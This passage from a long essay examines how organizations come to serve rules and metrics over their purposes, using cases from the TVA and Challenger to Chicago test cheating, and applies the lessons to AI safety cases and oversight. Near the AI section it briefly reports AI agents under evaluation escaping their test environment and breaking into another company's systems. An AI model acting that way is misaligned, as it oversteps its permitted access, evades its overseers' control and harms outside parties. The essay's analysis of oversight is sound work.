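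The existing institutions for farming were the state agricultural colleges and their county advisers. The TVA, a new federal agency in a region suspicious of Washington, needed their goodwill, so it ran much of its farm programme through them. The colleges had close ties to the better-off farmers and their lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation. People with the same background came to staff the TVA's own agricultural department, where they defended the colleges' interests. The TVA ended up opposing other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenants and conserve soil. It also gave up its early policy of keeping a broad strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

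Selznick called this process co-optation, in which an organization brings outsiders into its decisions to ward off a threat and lets them change what it decides. The grass-roots approach began as a way to serve the valley, but staff came to defend it for its own sake, because questioning the arrangement with the colleges seemed like questioning whether the TVA was democratic.

The French sociologist Michel Crozier gave a more sympathetic account of the doctrine in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book on bureaucracy. Selznick had noticed that specialists become narrow-minded and protective of their own group. Crozier thought the TVA contained these tendencies in two ways, through co-optation and a shared ideology. In his view, the ideology secured a minimum of loyalty at every level.

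It is not clear that the TVA lost sight of its main purpose. Its concessions on farming brought political support while it built its dams and power system, and a director could have defended them as a reasonable compromise. *Power Plays*, Richard Colignon's later historical reanalysis, offers a rival explanation that emphasizes New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and ruthless domination in the agency's early years. If Colignon is right, the farm policy may owe more to who won those conflicts than to anyone confusing means with ends.

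### Three kinds of rule in one gypsum plant

Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) is probably the most useful of the three books for someone designing a safeguard, because it compares rules that fared differently in the same workplace. Between 1948 and 1951, he and a team of students observed and interviewed people at a gypsum mine and factory he called Oscar Center. He named three patterns, each based on how managers and workers treated a particular rule.

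| Gouldner's pattern | Example | Who wanted the rule | How people explained a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock | No smoking | An outside insurer | Human nature | Everyone ignored it until an inspector came |
| Representative | Safety procedures | Managers and workers | Ignorance or carelessness | Both sides supported it, and managers relied on teaching |
| Punishment-centred | No absence without permission | Managers | Deliberate defiance | Managers imposed penalties and the miners resisted |

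The mock pattern is policy-practice decoupling. *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book, notes that in the punishment-centred pattern workers, too, sometimes imposed their will on a reluctant management.

People took the safety rules seriously even though they were at least as elaborate as the others, with meetings, inspections and accident reports. Workers didn't want to be hurt, and managers knew that accidents cost money and interrupted production, so each side could justify the rules by its own values. Workers also helped run them and pressed for rules that bound their supervisors. Because people treated a breach as a mistake, they usually responded by explaining the danger, which kept the rule's purpose clear. Gouldner did not single out feedback as a cause, but it must have helped that injuries were visible to everyone and happened near the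 practices that caused them.

The imposed rules spread after 1948, when an easygoing plant manager known as Old Doug died and Peel replaced him. Old Doug had run the plant with few rules and a good deal of give and take. Peel tightened discipline and supervision, and he stopped injured workers from recuperating in the sample room, where the work was light. Gouldner thought that impersonal rules appealed to managers because they reduced the friction of giving personal orders. But when a rule set out the least workers had to do, they also learned from it how little was enough. Unwilling workers did only that much, so managers supervised them more closely. The friction then returned, which seemed to make more rules necessary.

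A rule can acquire uses that have nothing to do with its purpose, which Crozier thought was Gouldner's best insight. A supervisor can overlook a breach in return for goodwill and enforce the same rule the next week as a punishment, and workers can insist on the letter of a rule when it suits them. Both sides then have reasons to keep the rule whether or not it serves its purpose.

Burawoy (1982), in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*, doubted that the representative pattern could extend far beyond safety. Gouldner had built each pattern from isolated rules, and management and workers happen to agree on safety but are much less likely to agree on the pace of work or what counts as a fair day's work. Burawoy also thought that Peel's rules might have come anyway, because the company had begun installing $1.5 million of new machinery shortly before Old Doug died,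 competition was increasing, and unemployment had weakened the workers' position.

Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, were more hopeful. They agreed that Gouldner's patterns depend on whose interests a rule serves, but argued that the causal link often runs the other way. They distinguished enabling procedures, which help employees master their work, from coercive ones, which managers use to extract effort and compliance. This distinction could explain why employees with more written procedures felt more alienated in some studies and less alienated in others. The researchers may have measured the number of procedures but not their kind.

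Even a rule that everyone supports may be bad. In *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, Mascini (2005) studied why staff at a coke factory broke safety rules. He observed that the usual response to disasters is to tighten regulation, which assumes that the rules are good and the people who break them are wrong.

The gypsum workers followed safety rules partly because they themselves could be injured. That motive carries over only partly to AI, because staff who test an AI model for dangerous abilities are mostly protecting strangers, often from harms that have never occurred. The staff may care a great deal about those harms, but they won't get the regular reminders of danger that miners get.

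### Workshops that kept their best workers

Robert Scott found a similar conflict in charities that had to earn money. His article *The Factory as a Social Service Organization* (1967) traces the history of American workshops for the blind. Their founders wanted to prepare blind people for ordinary jobs. Few employers would hire them, so the workshops employed them long-term and had to sell brooms, mops and other goods to pay their wages.

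From 1938, federal law gave the workshops preference in selling certain goods to the government. This brought steady orders, which the workshops had to fill on time and to an acceptable standard. Managers needed fast, reliable workers, and the best of these were also the most likely to succeed in an ordinary factory. Helping them move to such jobs would have served the original aim but hurt production, so managers had reason to keep the people who least needed a workshop and to turn away those who would have been slow to train.

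Each step was reasonable, since a workshop that couldn't fill its orders might have closed. The hypothetical AI therapist that never completes a cure falls into the same trap. Scott's later book, *The Making of Blind Men* (1969), describes a related pattern across agencies for the blind. They concentrated on children and employable adults, who appealed to donors, although most blind Americans were elderly.

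Scott explains the sequence of pressures well but is weaker on what would have happened to the workers outside the workshops. Many employers were prejudiced, and some skilled workers may have preferred the workshop to looking for a job elsewhere. Knowing how many workers the workshops held back would require following similar workers who left.

### The Townsend movement and the polio foundation

Two American organizations lost their original goals within about 20 years of each other, and what they did next was very different.

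Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, proposed in 1933 that the government pay $200 a month to every retired citizen over 60 who agreed to spend it within the month. He meant to relieve poverty among the old and revive the economy. His supporters formed clubs across the country, which had more than two million members by 1936. But Congress had passed a different pension scheme, Social Security, in 1935, and the Second World War brought back full employment. By 1951 the movement had fewer than 60,000 members.

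In *Organizational Transformation* (1955), Messinger studied what was left of the Townsend movement. He began by observing that a movement's organizations may stay intact long after the movement has lost momentum. The Townsend clubs and newspaper were originally meant to help win a pension. As members drifted away, the leaders needed other income, so they promoted vitamins and other goods under the Townsend name. Local clubs held card parties and other social events to keep people coming. Nobody formally dropped the pension plan, but more and more of the work went into keeping the organization going.

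President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Its March of Dimes campaigns raised money to treat polio patients and find a way to prevent the disease. The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's research, and in 1955 a large trial showed that his vaccine worked. David Sills, who had been studying the foundation's volunteers at its request, published *The Volunteers* in 1957. He expected the foundation to find a new purpose, and in 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis. It still exists as March of Dimes. This change of purpose is an example of goal succession, and donors could decide whether to support the new aim.

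Sills gave part of the credit to the foundation's structure. National headquarters controlled research and general policy, while local chapters raised funds and helped patients, so a chapter had little opportunity to turn into a social club. Many volunteers already saw the foundation as more than a campaign against one disease. Some valued it as a way to serve their community, others as a new way of organizing medical progress.

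The foundation also had a fund-raising network and experience of paying for medical research, both of which were useful against other diseases, whereas the Townsend clubs had mainly a shared belief in one pension plan. Success must have mattered too, since volunteers who had helped to defeat polio had good reason to trust the foundation with another disease, while Townsend's followers had watched Congress choose a different scheme. The Townsend movement was also made up largely of old people, so it needed constant new recruits just to stay the same size.

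The two organizations differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The foundation's officials may have been partly looking for a respectable way to keep their jobs, as a follower of Michels might object, but they committed themselves to an aim that outsiders could check. The Townsend leaders kept the old aim and did less and less to pursue it.

### British university audits

In 1986 the body that funded British universities began grading departments on their research and tied money to the grades. In the 1990s, assessors began judging teaching too. The government wanted evidence that universities were spending public money well and hoped assessment would improve them.

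Marilyn Strathern wrote about these audits from her experience as head of social anthropology at Cambridge. Her essay "Improving Ratings" (1997) contains the best-known summary of the problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who had made a narrower point about monetary policy. Strathern was particularly concerned about teaching. Students may understand a difficult lecture only much later, but assessors need evidence at the time of the audit. Departments therefore wrote down aims and objectives and showed that they had procedures for meeting them.

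In *Audit Culture and Anthropology* (1999), the anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright described the effort that departments put into assembling paper trails for assessors. They argued that audit also changed how academics thought of themselves, because they learned to judge their own work by what an assessor could count. This is what Power meant by an audit colonizing an organization.

Strathern, Shore and Wright knew academic work intimately, and their accounts describe changes in outlook that a questionnaire would probably miss. But they were being audited themselves, and professionals rarely like being inspected. They did not measure whether students learned less than before, so it's hard to separate harm to teaching from irritation at having to account for it.

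Publication data provide a partial check on the effects of research assessment. Henk Moed's *UK Research Assessment Exercises* (2008) examined nearly 20 years of British scientific papers. When the 1992 exercise asked for total publication counts, scientists published substantially more. When the 1996 exercise put quality ahead of quantity, they gradually placed more papers in journals with high citation rates. Before the 2001 exercise, more staff put their names to joint papers, which increased the number institutions could list as active in research, but output did not rise to match.

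Scientists were evidently responding to the criteria. But the move to better journals in the mid-1990s may be just what the government wanted, so responding to a target can at least partly serve the target's purpose. The extra co-authors are a better example of effort that went only into the record.

### Law schools and their rankings

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990, with the stated aim of helping applicants choose. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the rankings' effects in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). *Engines of Anxiety* draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. At the time of their research, reputation surveys made up 40% of a school's score, admissions selectivity 25%, graduates' employment 20% and resources such as spending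 15%.

Deans generally thought the ranking formula was crude, but they couldn't ignore the ranking because applicants used it. A school that fell in the ranking attracted weaker applicants, which lowered its selectivity score and could push it down again the next year. Schools therefore shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high admission test scores. Some placed promising applicants with low scores in part-time programmes, which the formula did not count. Careers staff spent time tracking down recent graduates to fill in the employment figures, which left them less time to advise students. Some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

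Much of this is a rational response to an incentive, but Espeland and Sauder also found signs of means-ends inversion. Admissions officers described turning away people they would once have wanted, because admitting them would lower the school's median test score. Staff who criticized the rankings still felt proud or ashamed when their own school's rank changed. Meyer and Rowan would have expected law schools to keep the rankings separate from their everyday work, but *The Discipline of Rankings* (Sauder and Espeland, 2009) argues that such reactions prevented this. A dean can assign an accreditation report to a committee and forget about it, but a published rank reaches every applicant, employer and alumnus at once.

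Several publications rank business schools by different methods, and Sauder and Espeland found in *Strength in Numbers?* (2006) that this weakened the influence of any one ranking. A dean whose school had fallen in one ranking could point to another, and the disagreement reminded people that the rankings were imperfect. Law schools have had less success by refusing to take part. Yale, which had held first place since 1990, stopped supplying data to U.S. News in 2022, and many other schools followed. The magazine changed its formula but kept ranking them using public information.

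This is stronger evidence than a study of one office, because Espeland and Sauder conducted interviews across many schools at different ranks and found similar pressures. They documented where the schools' money and attention went, but didn't show whether the rankings produced worse lawyers.

### How researchers came to these cases

Scholars who want to explain means-ends inversion naturally study organizations where it seems to have happened. These case studies are a good way to learn how inversion happens, but they can't show how common it is or what makes it more likely.

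Suppose that 1,000 agencies count their staff's output and 50 of them come to treat the count as the goal. Suppose that another 1,000 don't count output, and 50 of them lose sight of their purpose in some other way. A researcher who studies ten of the first 50 will find that counting came before the inversion every time, and may describe each step accurately. That wouldn't show that agencies are safer without counts, since the rate is 5% in both groups. To discover this, the researcher would also have to study agencies that kept to their purpose.

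Not all of these researchers set out to study failures. When Selznick studied the TVA, it was at the height of its prestige as a model of democratic administration, and the foundation Sills studied was succeeding. But several went in with Merton's theory in mind, which must have affected what they noticed. Retelling adds to this bias, because people remember the cases with an ironic ending. For example, Martin's summary of Ridgway includes the rushed interviews at the employment agency but leaves out the interviewers who shared their job openings.

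Comparisons within one setting suffer less from this problem, because the researcher sees both a rule that kept its purpose and one that lost it. The two sections Blau studied shared an employer and a system of records, and the rules Gouldner studied applied in the same plant. Such comparisons are still small, and the workplace itself may have been unusual.

Timing also affects what a researcher finds. Gouldner attributed the growth of rules at the gypsum plant largely to a new manager, who needed them to establish his authority. But as Burawoy pointed out, the plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change had threatened the old, lenient way of working. If Gouldner had studied any of the first five changes, he would probably have concluded that a new manager makes little difference to the rules.

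## Inquiries into accidents where the safety paperwork was complete

Accident investigators choose their cases by outcome even more strictly than sociologists do, because inquiries are held only after something has gone wrong. But they get evidence that a visiting researcher rarely sees, since they can demand documents, question witnesses separately, and compare what people signed with what they knew when they signed it. Inquiries are therefore the best source on how safety paperwork can look complete while the danger remains.

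The main weakness of these inquiries is hindsight. Investigators who know which part failed tend to read every old memo about that part as a warning, and they have little reason to read similar memos about parts that held. An inquiry's account of who did what, and when, is usually more reliable than its judgment of what people should have noticed.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached an air duct that was very hot. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to design decisions from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

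Eighteen months before the fire, the Ministry of Defence had finished a long search for dangers of this kind. Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod's took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

According to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct that later ignited XV230's fuel. In the third phase, the ministry's Nimrod project team graded the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". The team's leader later told the inquest, Army Technology reported, that the analysis's rating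 of "improbable" for such an explosion was too low and that a higher one would have led to further action.

Each party had its own reason for signing. BAE Systems had rushed the work, and at handover meetings in 2004 it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were still open. The project team had given the job to a fairly junior person with little supervision, and nobody there read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed without reading any of them. Many people also assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

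Only part of this is means-ends inversion, since hiding open hazards from a customer is closer to fraud. The project team and QinetiQ had less to gain from a bad safety case, yet they too treated getting it signed as the goal. In November 2004, a few months before the case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. H73 covered that kind of duct, but the finished case still listed the hazard as tolerable.

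*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. Many were so long and obscure that the worst hazards were lost among trivial ones. They described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. They were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe, and their auditors looked more at process than substance. Very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew that the aircraft had a safety case. Years earlier, a witness had made a similar complaint about the railways, telling Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

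Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety, and keeping them short. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. ONR's *Safety cases*, the British nuclear regulator's guide for inspectors, now includes an appendix on the Nimrod, so regulators evidently remember the accident. Finding out whether safety cases have improved would require comparing recent ones with the faults that later came to light.

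### How NASA followed its rules before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had recommended a delay because they feared the effect of cold on the rubber. Their managers reversed the recommendation after NASA challenged it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognize the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The usual explanation was that NASA's managers had broken their own rules to keep to the schedule.

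The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same belief, because she was looking for a case of organizational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations and found that all three had complied with NASA's rules. In one, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 after serious O-ring damage, and a manager waived it before every remaining flight. The commissioners were angry because they thought he had ignored the constraint. At NASA, however, a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception that the review had approved.

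Vaughan reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters, drawing on an archive of more than 122,000 pages. She found a recurring sequence of five steps: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of the raised risk, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. Under the original design, engineers expected no erosion of the O-rings. When the first damage appeared, they calculated how much the joint could tolerate and set a limit. The next successful flight made that limit a precedent, and when worse damage appeared, they analysed it and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to regard a departure from their own standard as normal after it has repeatedly done no harm.

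NASA had a four-tier flight readiness review to catch safety problems. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the same material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts had dropped out, so the senior reviewers could do little but approve the earlier judgment. Before Challenger's last launch, the engineers worried about the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, when normally someone had to prove that it was safe. They had a reasonable argument but little data to support it, because NASA had given low priority to testing O-rings in the cold.

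That evening resembles the last step of Merton's account, in which a procedure that usually works fails in a case its designers did not foresee. But the participants saw demanding numbers as protection against guesswork, which it probably was most of the time, and did not think they were putting procedure before safety.

Vaughan's work also shows hindsight in an official inquiry. The commission had three months. Fifteen working engineers took part in the pre-launch teleconference, and the commission called the seven who had opposed the launch but none of those who had favoured it. It was shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but had not obtained the charts for other parts of the shuttle, which used the same words. It also reported that a NASA technician had described the design as "unacceptable" in 1977. He had actually said that leaving the design unchanged was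 unacceptable, and he later helped to make the changes he had proposed.

Vaughan's explanation has critics too. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Even if everyone followed the rules, they may still have chosen badly, since NASA could have stopped flying until it had a joint that worked as designed.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found the same pattern in how NASA had handled foam strikes. They violated the design requirements, but shuttle after shuttle survived them, and NASA came to treat them as a maintenance problem. NASA had introduced a category called "in-family" for problems within its experience, so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. It put foam strikes in that category, and they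 got less attention. The board also found that managers had gradually undone many of the reforms made after Challenger. Vaughan worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*, so the board's agreement with her theory is not independent support for it.

The board also recorded cases where NASA's system worked. NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, because of wiring faults and cracked parts in the fuel lines. The reviews worked much better for problems that looked new and plainly dangerous than for problems NASA had already accepted.

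### Boeing and delegated certification

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the causes. To compete with Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on an old airframe and added software called MCAS to correct the handling. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

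The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017 as an amended version of the existing 737. Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the safety analysis. Delegating this work makes sense because nobody knows a design better than its engineers, and the practice had a long and mostly successful history. But it weakens the back-check, because the regulator's measurements come from the manufacturer's employees. Some doubts still reached the FAA, but congressional investigators found that its managers had overruled their own engineers.

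The 737 MAX is weak evidence of means-ends inversion. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that investigators for the House committee's Democratic majority also blamed deception by Boeing. Certifying the aircraft as a variant saved airlines the cost of simulator training, so Boeing had an ordinary commercial reason to pursue the certificate. The case does show that a regulator can keep its formal authority after losing most of its ability to check.

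### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes between the two terms in its title. Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as audits, training and safety cases. The safety of work is whether the job itself hurts anyone. The paper divides safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that safety matters, demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the organization is safe, administrative safety work follows its internal safety rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace or equipment. The Nimrod's safety case took years of demonstrated and administrative work, but nobody installed a fire suppression system in the compartment where the fuel ignited.

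In an earlier paper, *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), Rae and Rob Alexander described checks that make people more confident but cannot reveal a fault. A check is informative only if an unsafe system is less likely to pass it than a safe one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people are 90% confident that a design is safe. A signed form from a review that passes 99% of safe designs and 98% of unsafe ones should raise their confidence only to 90.1%. The same form from a review that passes 99% of safe designs but only 20% of unsafe ones should raise it to 97.8%.

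QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case was almost worthless as evidence that the case was sound, since a reviewer who has not read the reports will sign a bad one as readily as a good one. NASA's flight readiness review is harder to judge because it was informative about some faults and nearly useless for others. An overseer therefore needs to ask which faults a check could find, rather than rely on its general reputation for rigour.

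### How far the analogy reaches AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI are open to the same drift as NASA and Boeing. They look for four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure.** Companies and countries are racing each other, so staff who want to delay a release have to justify the delay.
- **False assurance from success.** Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one.
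- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams and product teams work separately, and a worrying finding may never reach the people who decide on a release.
- **Weak independent oversight.** Companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

As evidence, they cite safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Such an escape is serious, but it doesn't by itself show normalization. Showing that would require evidence of earlier, smaller escapes that staff had investigated and chosen to tolerate.

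Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they argue by analogy, and that the resignations and the revisions to safety frameworks would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest distinguishing learning from normalization by what precedes a revision. A company that is learning should revise its framework when new safety information appears, whereas normalization would produce looser rules after a competitor's move. They say nobody has yet tested this systematically.

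They also overstate the contrast when they write that the mechanisms appeared singly in the historical cases and appear together in AI. Vaughan found that no single factor explained Challenger and that production pressure and structural secrecy worked in combination. A more important difference is that NASA had a specification. Everyone could see that O-ring erosion departed from it, even if they later excused the departure. AI developers often have no agreed statement of how a model should behave under a given test, so a company can drift without leaving a trace in its records.

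### Would the Nimrod remedies work for an AI safety case?

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer could make. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The others are that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. In November 2026, after a pause in training that autumn, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It also said it would require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

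The Nimrod had a safety case, so requiring one would not have saved XV230. A better test of any proposed safeguard is whether it would have exposed hazard H73.

| Safeguard | Would it have exposed H73? | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No signature while hazards are open | Yes at the handover, but the project team could still have closed it wrongly later | List every unresolved risk at the front, with the name of whoever closes it and their evidence |
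| An independent reviewer | Only one who read the reports | Have the reviewer trace several claims back to the raw test results |
| Input from users and maintainers | Perhaps; they knew the aircraft, but decades of fuel leaks had come to seem normal | Include the staff who run and monitor the model |
| A case for the opposite conclusion | Probably, by challenging the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway | Give a second team the time and access to argue against release |
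| Reopening the case after an incident | Very likely, because XV227's duct burst four months before the case was finished | Decide beforehand which incidents and changes to the model cancel the approval |

These are guesses about one accident. The Nimrod hazard was also easier to find than many AI hazards, since anyone who looked at the right compartment could see that fuel might reach a hot duct. With AI, a diligent team could write a thorough argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability and still be wrong, because its tests failed to bring the ability out.

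Haddon-Cave's advice to write the safety case in-house also needs care when applied to AI companies. For the Ministry of Defence, it meant taking the work back from the manufacturer and giving it to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. An AI company is usually both manufacturer and operator, so a case written in-house has the same weakness as Boeing's delegated certification. The company's staff would still have to write most of it because they know the system best, but someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release should be able to reject it.

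Reopening the safety case after incidents looks like the most promising of the five safeguards, but NASA's experience suggests how it could fail. NASA repeatedly examined O-ring damage after flights, and each time the examiners were free to raise the limit on acceptable damage. An AI developer that reopens its safety case after every incident could loosen its limits in the same way. To prevent this, it could write down its limits before testing starts and require approval from outside the release team to loosen them later.

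## Statistical studies of schools, hospitals and certified firms

An accident inquiry starts from one failure, whereas statistical studies cover hundreds or thousands of schools, hospitals or companies, including those where nothing went wrong. The studies can therefore estimate how common a problem is and how much good a target did alongside the harm.

Many of these studies compare the official measure with an independent measure of the same purpose that nobody has a reason to manipulate. Suppose pupils' scores rise by 0.6 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary) on a test that decides their school's future, but the same pupils gain only 0.2 on a similar test with no consequences. If both tests cover the same skills, about a third of the official gain is real learning, and the rest comes from something specific to the official test.

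Other studies test whether outcomes changed when a target took effect. This requires estimating what would have happened without the target, and most disagreements are about that estimate.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Chicago's public schools tested pupils every year, but before 1996 little depended on the results. Then the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and holding back pupils in some grades if their scores were too low. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who cheated, for example by altering answer sheets. The data contained pupils' answers to every question from more than 40,000 classes between 1993 and 2000, counting a class once for each year.

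This kind of cheating leaves two traces. Scores jump one year and fall back the next, because the pupils haven't learned anything extra. Many pupils in the class also give the same unlikely run of answers. The two traces are only weakly related in honest classes, but Jacob and Levitt found far more jumps in scores than this weak relationship predicted among the classes with the most suspicious answers. From the excess, they estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they tested their method by altering six answers for half of a class, it detected the change less than 60% of the time.

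After 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others, which were less threatened by the new rules. Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, probably because their teachers had to handle two different tests at once.

In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt check the official test scores by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks later, under conditions that ruled out cheating.

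| Type of class | Reading gain on the official test | Reading gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspected of cheating to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Gains are measured in test points from the previous spring, and the city's average gain on the official reading test was 14.3. On the retest, the classes where cheating was most likely lost more than half of their gain. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept all of theirs, so the retest distinguished good teachers from dishonest ones.

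Changing answers is fraud, so Jacob and Levitt's study doesn't show how many teachers had come to value scores above learning. Jacob and Levitt thought proper safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. Legal ways of raising scores are harder to prevent.

### Score inflation

*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) defines score inflation as larger gains on a high-stakes test than on a low-stakes one. A teacher can cause it without cheating, by having students practise the kinds of question that come up every year and spending less time on the rest of the subject.

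In 1991 the education researcher Daniel Koretz and his colleagues described an American school district that had switched to a similar test from another publisher. Third-graders' average maths score immediately fell by about half a school year, then returned to its old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when it was the official test. Much of the gain on each test was skill specific to that test.

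Later studies used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes in each state. Schools have little reason to prepare for it because the results have no consequences for them. Koretz and Sheila Barron used it in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998) to check Kentucky's new state test, on which schools could earn cash rewards. In two years, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the top quarter. On NAEP they didn't rise at all. In maths, gains on the state test were roughly four times those on NAEP. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) raised similar doubts about the gains in Texas.

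The discrepancy has been smaller in recent years. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic, scores rose every two years by an average of 0.060 standard deviations on state tests and 0.014 on NAEP. The difference would move a typical pupil by only about two percentile points, but it is three-quarters of the progress that the states reported.

Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a state test can cover material that the state's schools teach and NAEP leaves out. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, warned that even real learning carries over only partly from one test to another. They thought simply comparing trends was useful only when the disparity was very large. The disparity in Kentucky's reading scores is easily large enough, but a difference of 0.05 is not.

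An independent measure can also be less precise than the official one. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, while state tests cover nearly every pupil. Reardon and colleagues estimate that sampling error accounts for about half of the variation in NAEP's two-year trends. For the years since 2015, combining the two tests and correcting for the state tests' bias cut the typical error in estimating a state's NAEP trend by about half, compared with using NAEP alone. Inflated scores can therefore be informative if someone has measured the inflation.

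### Real gains under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required every American state to test pupils annually and act on schools that did badly. Some states already had such systems, so the law changed less for them. *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared those states with states where consequences for schools were new, using trends in scores on NAEP, a national test separate from the state tests. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 59th. Because the gain appeared on NAEP, coaching for the state tests can't easily explain it.

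An earlier paper, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010), found that the maths gains were concentrated among younger pupils, particularly disadvantaged ones. It found no improvement in reading, although schools had shifted teaching time towards both subjects. The estimates assume that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar paths. They also don't show what pupils lost in subjects that got less time.

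The same policy can therefore produce both score inflation and real learning. The law could have succeeded even if state scores were inflated, and the NAEP gains do not show that those scores were accurate.

### English hospital targets

In the early 2000s, the English government rated hospital and ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run these services, from zero to three stars. Waiting times counted heavily, and the chief executive of a zero-star trust could lose their job.

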